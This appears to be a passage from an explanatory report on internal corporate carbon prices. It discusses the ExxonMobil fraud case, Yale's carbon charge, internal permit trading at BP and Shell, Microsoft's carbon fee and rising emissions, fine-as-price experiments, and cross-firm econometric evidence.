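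ExxonMobil's main argument was that its models were internal, so a carbon cost that was too low would deceive only the company itself, which had no reason to mislead itself into bad investments. This is a good argument when the carbon cost is a forecast of a future tax, because a company that underestimates the tax will eventually lose money. It is weaker when applied to the people inside the company, since a team that wants approval today may have moved on long before a tax arrives. It would not work at all for a damage price, because a company that underestimates the harm it does to others pays nothing for the error.

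ExxonMobil also argued that higher carbon costs would not have changed any decision. The state's expert had put the proxy cost into 27 of the company's models, and the projects still returned 12.7% a year on average. Ostrager found this persuasive. He also noted that the expert had misunderstood some of the models and that at least 19 of them were not used to make investment decisions.

The judge also noted that every model still showed a positive cash flow before discounting, but a bad investment can pass that test. At $30 a tonne, the factory in the example earns $120 million on an outlay of $100 million and is still a bad investment at 8%. ExxonMobil's expert made the stronger claim that no decision based on net present value would have changed. If so, either the projects were profitable enough to absorb $80 a tonne or the models were a poor sample. Studies of many firms offer some evidence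 that those with an internal price move capital between divisions, but the judgment contains no example of a project that either of ExxonMobil's prices stopped.

### What the judge decided

Ostrager dismissed the case on 10 December 2019. The state did not have to prove that ExxonMobil intended to deceive, but it did have to prove that the company had made a misleading statement that would have mattered to a reasonable investor. He found that the state had not proved this. No investor testified to having been misled, and the share price did not rise when the 2014 reports came out. A Wells Fargo analyst whom the state relied on had apparently believed that project budgets included the proxy cost, but he read the reports about a year after they came out, and they did not change his view of the company.

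The judge held that it would be "manifestly inappropriate" for a court to rule that ExxonMobil should have applied its default GHG costs uniformly, or set them equal to the proxy cost. The attorney general declined to appeal, according to a letter to a federal court from ExxonMobil's law firm, Paul, Weiss (2020).

The judge was not asked whether $4.86 was a sensible guess for 2065 or whether $80 was enough, and he did not rule on whether the prices were adequate. He wrote that this was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case" and that he did not mean to absolve ExxonMobil of responsibility for contributing to climate change.

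Both prices were forecasts of regulation, and the Alberta rate was low because Alberta's law was lenient. Neither price measured the damage from a tonne of carbon, so neither side had argued about that damage. ExxonMobil explained in its 2014 report that the proxy cost was not the social cost of carbon, which it considered too speculative.

In the factory example, the net present value is about +$14.3 million at a price of $4.86 and −$86.6 million at $80. A company that forecasts the law perfectly will use $4.86 wherever the law is as lenient as Alberta's, and will build. ExxonMobil's planners could have been completely honest and still have counted nothing for harm they expected no government to charge for.

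### What a disclosure rule can show

ExxonMobil's shareholders had to file proposals before they learned even the outline of its method. Companies that follow IFRS S2, a climate disclosure standard from the foundation behind the accounting rules that most countries use, now have to disclose some of this information without being asked. They must explain whether and how they apply a carbon price in decisions such as investments, and give the price per tonne they use to assess the costs of their emissions. The standard applies where a country adopts it or a company chooses to follow it.

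Investors can see from these answers whether a company has an internal price at all, since a company without one would disclose that, according to the International Sustainability Standards Board's (ISSB's) *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures*. They can compare the price with the permit price or a damage estimate, and see whether it falls from year to year. They can also ask why a company that expects strict climate laws uses a low price in its budgets. If the rule had applied to ExxonMobil in 2014, the company would probably have had to publish something about its GHG cost as well as the $80.

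It is less clear how much the company would have had to publish. The ISSB did not specify what kind of price a company should report, but it expects the accompanying explanation to make the kind clear. For Kearl, a company could truthfully report a price of $24.30 a tonne, and readers could work out the $4.86 only if they also knew that the price applied to 20% of the emissions. A company that uses different prices in different places might report a range, which would not show how many of its tonnes are priced at the low end.

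The rule does not require a company to have an internal carbon price, or set a minimum for those that do. Nor does it require a company to list the projects the price stopped, the exceptions managers granted, or the sales forecasts that rose after a carbon cost was added. IFRS defines an internal carbon price as one that a company uses to assess the financial implications of things such as changes in investment and future costs of cutting emissions. A price based only on forecasts of regulation fits that definition, so a company can comply in full without estimating the harm its emissions do.

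The standard is also meant to give investors information that is material to them. Ostrager concluded that no reasonable investor in 2013 to 2016 would have acted on guesses about carbon costs twenty or thirty years ahead for projects the company had not identified. The ISSB, which was writing a reporting standard rather than deciding a fraud case, took a different view of what investors need and included internal carbon prices among the figures that companies in every industry should report.

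## Fees and internal trading that charge managers

An internal carbon fee takes money out of a unit's budget for every tonne the unit emits. It therefore affects managers who never propose an investment, including those who only book flights or set thermostats. At ExxonMobil, by contrast, planners could lower a carbon cost by entering a different number in a model, without affecting anyone's budget.

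### How an internal fee works

Suppose a software company charges its divisions $30 per tonne of emissions. At the end of the year, the finance department calculates the sales division's emissions from its electricity bills, fuel and air tickets, using standard figures for the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour or kilometre flown. It finds 4,000 tonnes from flights and 1,000 from offices, so it deducts $150,000 from the division's budget. The money goes into a fund, which the company spends on solar panels or carbon credits, or returns to the divisions by some rule.

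Emissions are easy to measure for electricity but hard to measure for purchased goods. Few buyers know what a supplier emitted to make a server, so a firm often multiplies the money spent by an industry average. If the average is 0.3 tonnes per $1,000 of electronics, a unit that buys $10 million of servers pays for 3,000 tonnes, even if the supplier switches its factory to wind power. The unit can lower the charge only by spending less, unless the firm collects real figures from its suppliers.

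When a company's sales division pays a $150,000 internal fee into the company's own fund, the company as a whole is no poorer because the money only moves between its accounts, whereas a tax on a dye works for polluting a river takes money out of the firm. An internal fee can therefore change behaviour only through the people whose accounts it affects.

Suppose the sales manager could replace half the division's flights with video calls, which would save 2,000 tonnes but lose $40,000 of profit on sales. At $30 a tonne, the division would avoid $60,000 in fees and come out $20,000 ahead. If the manager's bonus is 1% of the division's profit, the manager gains $200. In general, the manager gains β × a × (p − c), where β is the share of the division's profit that reaches the manager, a is the number of tonnes cut, p is the price per tonne and c is the division's cost per tonne cut. Raising the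 price from $30 to $100 increases the gain from $200 to $1,600. But if β is zero, perhaps because the company pays its managers by sales volume, the gain is zero at any price.

A finance department can also unintentionally cancel the fee's effect by raising the division's budget each year by whatever the fee came to, because the manager then saves nothing by flying less. A fixed top-up of $150,000 avoids this problem, because a manager who cuts the fee to $90,000 keeps the remaining $60,000.

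Standing within the firm can partly replace money as an incentive. A manager whose division ranks last in a table the board reads may care more about that ranking than about $200.

The fund gives the fee a second way to cut emissions, which works even if every manager ignores the charge. A company that emits a million tonnes and charges $10 for each collects $10 million. It could spend that on cuts that cost $50 a tonne and save 200,000 tonnes, although no manager would pay $50 to avoid a $10 fee. The fee also gives the fund a regular income that does not need approval in each year's budget, although the company could spend the same $10 million without charging anybody.

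### The Yale pilot

Yale University came closest to running an experiment on internal fees. The idea came from William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who did much to develop the social cost of carbon, according to Yale Daily News' *Yale carbon charge sets example* (2017). For six months from December 2015, the university tested a charge of $40 a tonne in 20 buildings of different kinds. The charge was close to the US government's estimate at the time of the damage done by each tonne.

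Yale divided the buildings into four groups of five. The first group received information about its emissions and paid nothing. The second had a target for cutting emissions, and its buildings paid if they missed it and earned money if they beat it. Buildings in the third group paid the charge and shared the proceeds among themselves. Those in the fourth also paid the charge, and got part of the money back to invest in saving energy.

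In a 2017 commentary in *Nature*, Kenneth Gillingham, Stefano Carattini and Daniel Esty reported that buildings with a carbon charge used less energy than buildings without one. Esty told the Yale Daily News that the results were strong and robust, and showed that "when people have to pay for a harm, they work to reduce it". Some managers chose measures with higher upfront costs, such as occupancy sensors, thermal window shades and LED bulbs, according to the Electrochemical Society's *To Cut Power Use, Put a Price Tag on Carbon*.

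"Robust" overstates what groups of five buildings can show. A building's energy use changes for many reasons unrelated to carbon, such as a new laboratory or a broken boiler. Suppose these push a typical building 10% above or below its predicted use. The standard error is then 10/√5, or about 4.5%, for the average of five buildings, and about 6.3% for the difference between two groups of five. A researcher would need a gap of roughly 13% to be fairly sure that it wasn't chance. If the 15 buildings in the other three groups count as one group, the gap needed falls to about 10%, which is still a large saving to expect from changes to light bulbs and window shades in six months.

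The pilot is decent evidence that a charge can have an effect, but poor evidence about which version works best. The researchers concluded that how the university handed out the revenue affected the results, that managers responded better when they thought the rules were fair, and that clear communication mattered. Gillingham gave much of the credit to monthly progress reports. The first conclusion is the shakiest because it depends on comparing groups of five. The managers also knew they were in a trial that the university was watching, which could have made any of the four versions look better than it would in ordinary use.

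Yale introduced a carbon charge for more than 250 buildings on 1 July 2017. These buildings accounted for nearly 70% of the campus's carbon dioxide emissions, according to the Green Fiscal Policy Network's *Yale launches carbon charge for campus buildings and departments* (2017). The university measures each building's use of electricity, steam, natural gas and chilled water. It left out buildings smaller than 5,000 square feet and those with complicated ownership, according to the Yale Alumni Magazine.

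At first the scheme was revenue-neutral, meaning that Yale paid out everything it collected. Let unit i emit eᵢ tonnes, let E be the campus total and let p be the price per tonne, so that Yale collects pE. If Yale refunded each unit in proportion to its current emissions, the unit would receive (eᵢ/E) × pE = peᵢ, exactly what it paid, and the charge would give it no reason to cut emissions. If the refund instead follows the unit's share of emissions in some past year, bᵢ, its net payment is peᵢ − bᵢpE, and an extra tonne costs it p(1 − bᵢ). At a price of $40, a department with 2% of past emissions would pay a net $39.20 for each extra tonne.

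This second rule also has a weakness. A revenue-neutral charge makes units compete with one another, but they face no net charge if their emissions all grow at the same rate. If every unit's emissions rise by 10%, for example, each unit's share stays the same and all net payments are zero.

Under Yale's version, the buildings that cut their energy use most got the largest refunds. But the student paper noted in 2017 that the sums were small beside a unit's annual budget. Yale later stopped returning the money and put it into a central fund for large projects, according to Yale Daily News' *Carbon Charge program set to fund climate initiatives*. By then the scheme covered 273 of about 500 buildings. The change leaves the incentive to cut a tonne of emissions almost unchanged, and the fund also pays for cuts that a building manager would not make alone.

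### Trading permits inside BP and Shell

A firm can cap its total emissions and let its units trade allowances instead of setting a price. BP, the British oil company, tried this after promising to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 10% below their 1990 level by 2010. A pilot ran from 1998 to the end of 1999, and the full scheme opened in January 2000. Jeffrey Morgheim, who presented the scheme to geologists in 2001, reported that units traded more than 1.5 million tons in its first year and that every part of the business participated.

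The argument for trading is that it lets a company cut emissions where cuts cost least. Suppose a refinery and an oil platform must each cut 10,000 tonnes, at a cost of $10 a tonne at the refinery and $60 on the platform. If the refinery cuts 20,000 tonnes and sells the platform 10,000 permits at $30 each, the refinery gains $200,000 and the platform saves $300,000. Emissions fall by the same amount as without the trade, and the company spends $500,000 less. This depends on the refinery receiving the $30 per permit, because otherwise its manager gets nothing for making twice the required cuts.

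Victor and House (2006), in *BP's emissions trading system*, interviewed key managers, and traders in several of BP's important business units, and found that no money changed hands when units traded permits. The trade magazine Environmental Finance reports that this was because BP was worried about the tax authorities. A payment from a refinery in one country to a platform in another moves taxable profit across a border, and the tax office that loses revenue may object. BP recorded the trades in shadow accounts instead.

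BP's emissions nonetheless fell by more than 10% between 1998 and 2001, and the company met its target about nine years early. Victor and House give the prices set by trading little of the credit. They concluded that trading's main effect was to make managers aware of emission cuts that saved money. They also found that the system was closer to a permit market with a safety valve, because managers let trading run until it cost more than the company was willing to bear. In a textbook permit market, the cap holds however expensive permits become.

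Pay was a second influence. Emissions targets were on the scorecards that helped decide what BP's managers earned, so β in the earlier formula was above zero even though there was no fee. A manager short of permits had a reason to find some because they helped meet the target. That reason would have been much the same whether the recorded permit price was $5 or $50.

The third was that the cuts were cheap. John Browne, BP's chief executive, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2004 that meeting the target had added around $650 million to the company's value, because most of the reductions came from stopping leaks and waste. BP could sell the gas it kept from leaking. Such cuts, like better lighting in a factory, save money even at a carbon price of zero, so managers need only notice them. Mark Akhurst, who worked on the scheme at BP, told *Environmental Finance* that trading was "a very good way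 of raising the profile of the issue".

It is impossible to tell how much the target, the scorecard and the market each contributed to BP's 10% cut, because every unit had all three at once. BP had no comparison group like Yale's information-only buildings, and managers' recollections in interviews of what moved them are a weak substitute. Still, the size of the savings makes it unlikely that the permit price caused most of the cut, since a price is needed most for cuts that lose money.

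Shell ran its own scheme from 2000 to 2002. Unlike BP's, it was voluntary for units. A voluntary market tends to attract units that expect to have spare permits and put off those that would have to buy, so it can end up with sellers and few buyers. Environmental Finance reports that the internal schemes did not produce clear financial signals, unlike government-run markets, where a firm that misses its cap pays a penalty and the cost of a tonne soon becomes clear. BP closed its scheme after 2001.

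### Microsoft's fee

Microsoft's carbon fee, which it has charged its business groups since 2012, is one of the longest-running. In an early interview, Trellis' *Microsoft's carbon pricing scheme*, the fee's architect described it as an incentive for the groups to help the company reach carbon neutrality. The fee at first covered direct emissions, purchased energy and business flights. Trellis' *Microsoft doubles carbon fee as it doubles down on ambition* reports that the company nearly doubled the rate to $15 a tonne in 2019, and that the proceeds had paid for offsets, energy efficiency and renewable power.

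The company then extended the fee to all of Scope 3, the emissions of its suppliers and customers. Microsoft dated this to 2020 in a 2022 post about the fee, but to January 2021 in a sustainability report. According to the report, the company also reviews each business group's scorecard of environmental commitments twice a year. So at Microsoft, as at BP, emissions affect managers' standing as well as their budgets.

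The company redesigned its fee in 2022, raising the rate for business travel to $100 a tonne to help pay for sustainable aviation fuel. It described setting the rate as a balancing act, "enough to encourage meaningful change", and said it would keep raising the fee, at an accelerating rate, until 2030.

Emissions have risen anyway. The figures below come from Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), and the company's fiscal years end in June.

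| Million tonnes of CO2e | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, by Microsoft's own criteria | 12.9 | 16.2 | 20.3 |
| Total, by standard scopes | 13.1 | 16.7 | 21.1 |
| Purchased energy, after counting clean-power contracts and certificates | 0.46 | 0.26 | 2.71 |
| Purchased energy, as the local grids generated it | 4.3 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Capital goods, such as buildings and servers | 3.4 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
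| Business travel | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Microsoft's total emissions, by its own criteria, grew by 58% in five years and by 25% in the last of those years. Day (2026), in *Microsoft's emissions surged 25% in 2025 during data center boom*, calls Microsoft the latest technology company to report such a setback while spending heavily on data centres for AI. Microsoft's electricity use more than tripled over the five years, from 10.8 to 37.0 terawatt-hours.

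Part of the last year's jump in Microsoft's reported emissions came from a change in which renewable energy certificates it uses. A certificate is a claim to have used a unit of clean power, and firms can buy it separately from the power itself. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) explains that the company stopped using certificates that did not bring new clean power to the grid. If its reported emissions from purchased energy had stayed at the 2024 level, the total would have grown by about 10% instead of 25%. The change in certificates explains only part of that difference, because some of the extra energy emissions came from new data centres.

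In a 2025 post, Microsoft wrote that its strategy since 2012 had included using the carbon fee to buy "environmental attributes", a term that covers such certificates. Some of the fee money may therefore have bought the kind of certificate the company has now given up. If a fund's money is spent badly, a company's reported emissions can fall while its actual emissions stay the same, and the managers who paid into the fund would see no difference.

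Emissions might have grown faster without the fee, so their growth doesn't prove that it failed. Over the same five years, revenue nearly doubled, and emissions per dollar of revenue fell by 18%. The company estimates that emissions would have reached 34 million tonnes in 2025 without four measures: carbon-free electricity, cleaner fuels, more efficient Xbox consoles and lower-carbon Surface computers. This estimate comes from the company's own model, and it doesn't show how many of the measures the fee caused or financed.

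At $15 a tonne, Microsoft's fee on all 20.3 million tonnes would come to about $304 million, or 0.1% of its revenue. The fee on capital goods would be about $136 million. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it would spend around $80 billion on AI data centres that fiscal year, so the capital goods fee would add less than 0.2% to the cost of building them, too little to make a manager cancel one.

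The fee could matter more for a data centre's power supply. Microsoft's purchased energy carries about 0.32 tonnes of CO2e per megawatt-hour on the local grids. A fee of $15 per tonne would add about $5 per megawatt-hour, or half a cent per kilowatt-hour, which might decide between two similar contracts. A fee of $185 per tonne, the central estimate of the damage, would add about $60 per megawatt-hour and could roughly double the cost of wholesale power in many places. The rate for most emissions may be above $15 by now, since the company planned yearly increases, but it would have to rise far more to affect how much computing the company builds.

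The $100 rate applies to business travel, which made up only about 1% of the company's emissions in 2025. A return flight between New York and London emits very roughly a tonne per passenger, so the fee would add about $100 to the ticket, enough for a manager to notice.

Microsoft has also changed how it spends the money. Its purchases of carbon removal, in which a supplier takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it, fell to 8.55 million tonnes in the first half of 2026 and the start of July, about 80% less than in the same period of 2025, according to BloombergNEF figures in *Microsoft Cuts Carbon Removal Buying by 80%* (2026). After a report that Microsoft was pausing its purchases, the company's sustainability chief said the programme had not ended but its pace or volume might change. Changemakr Asia's *The math behind Microsoft's plan to pause carbon removal purchases* suggests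 that Microsoft may already hold enough credits for its 2030 goal. That could well be right, and it would make the drop less alarming.

### When a charge becomes permission

A common objection to fees is that they may make people feel entitled to do what they pay for. The usual evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind when they were late. The researchers recorded late arrivals at ten centres for four weeks. Six of the centres, chosen at random, then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of ten minutes or more. Twelve weeks later they dropped it.

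Late arrivals at the six centres rose from an average of 8 a week each before the fine to 16 while it was in force and nearly 19 in the four weeks after it ended. The other four centres stayed between 8 and 10 throughout. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the design with data on each family and got the same result. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before.

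The economists offered two main explanations and could not choose between them. The first was that parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and had feared something worse than a small fine, such as losing their place. From the fine, they learned that 10 shekels was the worst they had to expect. The second was that parents had held back because they saw the teacher's extra time as a kindness. Once it had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they liked.

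If internal fees made people use more of what they were charged for, Yale's charged buildings should have used more energy than the others, but they used less. Yale's six-month trial was long enough to show such an effect, since the parents fined for late daycare pickups had changed their habits within about four weeks. BP's internal trading provides little evidence either way, because its managers couldn't pay for extra emissions with real money and still had a target to meet.

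Microsoft's travel is the closest match to the day-care centres, since people choose their own flights and some feel guilty about them. Travel emissions rose from 133,000 tonnes in fiscal 2023, the first year of the $100 rate, to 260,000 the year after. The rise could mean that people treated the fee as permission to fly, as the objection predicts, but travel was also recovering from the pandemic everywhere. Microsoft's travel emissions then fell to 239,000 tonnes in 2025, still below the 2020 level. These figures are consistent with the fee having worked, done nothing or backfired a little.

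The two explanations suggest when a firm should worry about charging a fee. Most managers probably feel no guilt about emissions before a firm introduces a charge, so the fee has no guilt to remove. The fee is more likely to cause problems by easing managers' fear of a worse penalty. A manager who suspects that high emissions could hurt a career may be relieved to face only a $15 fee. If the company also reviews a scorecard twice a year, managers still have reason to worry about their careers.

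Pigou's tax is also meant to give permission, so a dye works that pays it may keep dyeing. This becomes a problem when the price is far below the damage. Gneezy and Rustichini thought a large enough fine would have reduced lateness, but theirs let a parent be late by any amount for the price of half an hour's babysitting. A manager who thinks that paying the median internal fee settles the matter has paid for about a ninth of the damage.

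Who gets the money may matter too. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people to do a task and let them leave the work to a partner. A fine payable to the partner made no difference on average, because considerate people shirked more and selfish people shirked less. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, the considerate people did more of the work. They seem to have treated a payment to the partner as a purchase and a payment to someone else as a punishment. Timing may also matter. Teixeira (2024), in *Fines vs. Fees*, let people take money from another person and found that they took less if they had to pay a charge first, while an equal charge afterwards had no significant effect overall.

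Most internal fees go into the company's own fund, and the people harmed by the emissions receive nothing, so judging by the first experiment, managers will probably see the fee as a penalty. Offsets complicate this, because telling a manager that the fund has offset a flight's emissions implies that the harm has been paid for. Microsoft calculates its charge once a year, long after the traveller has flown. Adding the fee to the ticket price at booking would be closer to the version that worked in Teixeira's experiment.

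## What studies of many firms find

A scheme that works at Yale, BP or Microsoft might fail elsewhere, so economists have compared hundreds of companies that have an internal carbon price with companies that do not, mostly using the answers companies give to CDP. In the largest of these studies, direct emissions grew slightly more slowly at companies with a price, but total emissions were no lower. No study of this kind shows convincingly that the price caused any difference in emissions.

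### Why a fall after adoption proves little

Suppose a power company decides in 2016 to close its two oldest coal plants by 2019 because they lose money. In 2017 it announces a climate target that the closures will help it meet, and adopts an internal carbon price of $30 a tonne. By 2020 its emissions have fallen by a quarter. A researcher who compares it with a power company that has no internal carbon price and kept its coal plants may credit the price for the drop, although the plants would have closed anyway.

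Companies choose whether to adopt an internal carbon price, so adopters can differ from other companies before they start. *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* (2025) found such differences for a related choice, adopting a science-based target, which is an emissions goal meant to fit the Paris Agreement's limits on warming. In data from the year before each firm adopted a target, larger firms were more likely to adopt one, and firms with higher emissions were less likely. A researcher who ignored these differences would mistake them for effects of the target.

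The data also come from a selected group of companies. Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*, point out that CDP chooses which companies to survey, and that each company then decides whether to answer and whether CDP may publish the answer. They searched the public reports of 2,986 American companies for emissions targets. More than 1,000 had one in 2023, and 58% of those were missing from CDP's data. Nobody has published the same count for internal prices, although the team is now building a dataset of them.

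Existing laws make the comparison even harder. Suppose two refineries are identical except that one pays a carbon tax of $30 a tonne and the other pays no tax but applies an internal price of $30. If both prices affect decisions equally, the two refineries make the same cuts. A researcher who overlooked the tax would wrongly conclude that the internal price has no effect.

Many internal carbon prices copy legal ones. Aldy and colleagues list the power company AES, whose internal price of $5 matches Chile's carbon tax, and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, whose price of $48.40 matches Singapore's. The plants in those countries already pay the tax, so the internal price may have played no part in any cut in their emissions.

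Targets are a further complication because companies that set them also tend to adopt prices. In the panel of Lyu and colleagues, a science-based target raised the chance that a company had a price the following year by about 14 percentage points. Only a quarter of all the yearly records showed a price. Noting which companies have a target doesn't fully solve this, because targets change. Among the American companies with targets that Aldy and colleagues studied, 83% had revised one before its end date, and 42% of the revisions made the target less ambitious.

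### What happened to emissions

Lyu and colleagues started with 4,350 companies that answered CDP between 2014 and 2021 and kept the 2,024 with complete financial and governance data. Of these, 697 reported an internal carbon price. They compared direct (Scope 1) emissions at companies with and without a price, one and two years later.

They used regression, which estimates how an outcome differs with one factor while holding others constant. They held constant the outcome's previous value and the company's debt, cash, capital spending and variability of earnings, and allowed for anything that affected a whole country or industry in a given year. The table gives the difference between companies with a price and those without. A difference is statistically significant if one that large would rarely arise by chance.

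| Direct emissions | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth rate | −0.051 (borderline) | −0.058 (significant) |
| Emissions per dollar of revenue, relative to the sample average | +5% (not significant) | +7% (not significant) |
| Total emissions | +3% (not significant) | +5% (not significant) |

Lyu and colleagues interpret the first row as a cut of 0.05 to 0.06 percentage points in yearly growth. For a company that emits a million tonnes, this is about 500 tonnes in the first year. They also describe the cut as 22% to 25% of the average growth rate, which sounds larger because the average was only 0.23%.

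The true effect may be larger, because the reported units may be wrong. In half of the records, growth was between −0.85 and +0.65, which is a very narrow range for the yearly percentage change in a company's emissions. The figures make more sense as percentage changes in the logarithm of emissions. In that case the effect would be about 0.6% a year for a typical company, which is still small.

The last row is a reason to doubt the first. The regression for total emissions controls for the previous year's emissions, so it comes close to measuring growth, as the first row does. But its estimate has the opposite sign, with emissions about 3% higher at companies with an internal carbon price. Neither estimate is precise, and the two samples differ, but a solid effect on growth should have appeared in both.

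The regressions also lack firm fixed effects, which would remove whatever is constant about each company and so compare it with itself before and after adoption. As a result, an adopter whose emissions have always grown slowly counts as evidence that the price works. Lyu and colleagues do not list having a science-based target among the factors held constant in these regressions, although it strongly predicts adoption, so the estimated effect of the price could include the effect of the target.

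Another problem is that the regressions treat all adopters alike, even though companies use different types of internal price. A company that only buys offsets can call their cost its internal price without changing anything at its own plants. A company may also calculate an implicit price from emissions cuts it has already made, in which case the price results from the cuts.

Among the adopters, a higher price was associated with lower emissions per dollar of revenue a year later, but also with higher total emissions. A 1% higher price was associated with a 0.015% rise in total emissions, not the 1.5% that Lyu and colleagues report, because their coefficient of 0.015 relates the logarithms of price and emissions. Doubling a price from $30 to $60 would therefore imply total emissions about 1% higher and emissions per dollar lower by about 2% of the sample average. The simplest explanation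 is that companies with higher prices were growing faster. Neither relationship was statistically significant in the second year.

Two years is too short for a shadow price to do much, so the lack of a fall in total emissions does not show that internal prices are useless. If a company decides in 2017 to reject a coal-fired plant that would have opened in 2021, its emissions in 2018 and 2019 are the same as if it had approved the plant. The data also cover only direct emissions, so they would leave out most of the effect a fee could have at a company like Microsoft, where most emissions come from suppliers and purchased power.

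### Profits and investment

Lyu and colleagues also measured return on assets, which is operating profit as a percentage of everything a company owns. Companies with an internal carbon price earned 0.052 percentage points less in the following quarter than comparable companies, and 0.056 points less in the quarter after that. The average return was 1.83% a quarter, so the shortfall was about 3% of the average. Operating profit as a share of sales was also about 3% lower. The paper describes these as effects after one and two years, but its formula and results headings refer to quarters.

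Lyu and colleagues found that among companies with an internal carbon price, the level of the price made no measurable difference to profits. If the price itself reduced profits, a company that charged itself $100 a tonne should have lost more than one that charged $5. They conclude that the decision to adopt a price matters rather than its level. It is at least as likely that companies that adopt a price were already somewhat less profitable, perhaps because they were spending more on new equipment. Lyu and colleagues checked that capital spending did not change the result, but these regressions have no firm fixed effects either. In a breakdown by country, the loss was significant only in the United States and Turkey.

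Their evidence on investment comes closer to showing decisions. They had each division's profits and capital spending for 155 to 261 American companies a year, with about four divisions per company. If a company has a refinery that earns 16% on its assets and a battery business that earns 3%, one might expect the refinery to get more money when there is no carbon price. A carbon price might shift that money to the battery business, just as a price of $16 a tonne made the earlier factory a poor investment.

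The results fit this explanation. In companies with an internal carbon price, more profitable divisions invested a smaller share of their assets the next year than less profitable ones. Companies without a price showed no clear pattern. Lyu and colleagues present the effect as large, at about a quarter of average investment, but that estimate is for a 51-percentage-point gap in profitability, a figure inflated by a few extreme divisions. Between a division near the bottom quarter of profitability (3%) and one near the top quarter (16%), the gap in investment is about 0.3% of the division's assets, or 7% of average investment. Almost all of the effect came from companies with smaller boards.

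These regressions include firm fixed effects, which remove differences in how much each company invests overall but not in how companies share money among divisions. A company that was already putting money into loss-making new businesses would look the same before and after it adopted a price. The data also don't include each division's emissions, so they can't show that the money went from high-emitting divisions to low-emitting ones. Still, this is the best evidence from many firms that companies with a price make different investment decisions.

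Investors did not seem to react. Across about 100,000 monthly share returns, companies with an internal carbon price performed no better or worse than others, and the level of the price made no difference. Adjusting for risk revealed no consistent difference either, apart from a few in single countries, such as lower returns among Dutch adopters. Lyu and colleagues suggest that share prices already reflected the lower profits. Investors may equally have ignored a price that most companies used only in calculations.

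### Who adopts, and what the law has to do with it

Evidence on which companies adopt an internal carbon price is stronger than evidence on its effects. Arjan Trinks, Machiel Mulder and Bert Scholtens studied CDP companies from 2014 to 2017. Lyu and colleagues summarize the study as finding that strict climate policy and exposure to a legal carbon price made a company more likely to have an internal one, and that larger companies, heavier emitters and those with better environmental records were also more likely to have one.

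Lyu and colleagues found much the same. A ten-point increase in a company's environmental rating, on a 100-point scale, was associated with about a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of adopting an internal carbon price. Companies with larger direct emissions were also more likely to adopt one. Japan had the most adopters, with 106 of 275 companies, compared with 95 of 501 in the United States.

Companies with a science-based target also set prices about 20% higher, and having one fewer director on the board went with a price about 5% higher. Lyu and colleagues think smaller boards decide more quickly. That could be true, but a small board may also be a sign of a smaller or younger company, and the regression controls only for the traits it includes.

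The $27 gap that Bento and colleagues found between companies in countries with and without a legal carbon price has a similar weakness. Their matching did not account for companies' emissions or targets, and they describe their sample as highly selected. In 2016, about 600 companies said they used an internal price, but only about 140 published the figure. Within Europe, internal prices rose with national carbon prices, although at some price levels the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Bento and colleagues call the relationship causal, a stronger claim than matching alone can support. Still, legal prices plausibly influence internal prices rather than the reverse, because a national carbon tax can easily change a company's forecast and is hard for a company to change.

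Changes in the law offer a better test than differences between countries. Lyu and colleagues matched American companies with similar foreign ones and compared how each group changed after June 2017, when the United States announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement. This difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. Adoption of internal carbon prices among the American companies was about 12 percentage points lower than it would have been if they had followed the same trend as the foreign ones. The price level among adopters did not change significantly.

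Part of the 12-point estimate could reflect a rise in Europe instead of a fall in America. European permit prices roughly tripled during 2018, which may have encouraged European companies to adopt internal prices while American companies carried on as before. The comparison also covers only the period after the companies were matched, so it assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

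The same method showed no significant effect of two policies that moved the other way: Britain's 2019 law requiring net zero emissions by 2050, and Canada's federal carbon pricing system for industry, introduced the same year. Neither measurably changed the share of companies with an internal carbon price or the level of that price. For Canada, the paper's text reports a small rise in adoption while its results table shows a fall of about eight points, so that estimate deserves little weight even as a null result.

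These two policies might have had less effect for ordinary reasons. The data end two years after the policies began, many British and Canadian companies already had an internal carbon price, and the Canadian sample was small. Companies may also have expected both policies well before 2019. The American result supports the view that companies price carbon partly because they expect regulation, but the other two results do not confirm it.

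### Studies with better news

Several other studies found larger benefits than Lyu and colleagues did. Their samples are usually smaller, and their results are harder to believe.

Bangzhu Zhu and colleagues followed 500 listed American companies from 2011 to 2018 and, according to Lyu and colleagues, reported that adopting an internal price lowered emissions per employee by 13.5% and emissions per dollar of revenue by 15.7%. These effects are large, but both measures are ratios. A company's emissions per dollar also fall by 15.7% if its total emissions stay the same while its revenue grows by about 19%. Lyu and colleagues found no significant effect of adoption on emissions per dollar in their larger sample. Both results could be right if prices work better in America or if the effect takes more than two years, but selection is a simpler explanation.

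John Byrd, Elizabeth Cooperman and Kent Hickman used CDP data from 45 countries for 2015 to 2018. According to Lyu and colleagues' summary, adopting an internal carbon price was associated with lower emissions only in industries with high emissions and high capital costs, and the effect across the whole sample was not significant. A shadow price should matter most in these industries, because a steelmaker's carbon cost, for example, is large enough to change which plant it builds. Legal carbon prices also apply most often there. A result found in only one subgroup is weaker evidence, since testing enough subgroups is likely to turn up an effect in one by chance.

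Ma and Kuo (2021) followed 132 multinationals from 2013 to 2017 and found that using an internal price raised return on assets by 1.1%. They combined matching with fixed effects, which controls for lasting differences between companies better than the profit regressions of Lyu and colleagues do. But a company is more likely to start a voluntary climate scheme when business is going well, and fixed effects cannot separate the scheme's effect from that of the good years.

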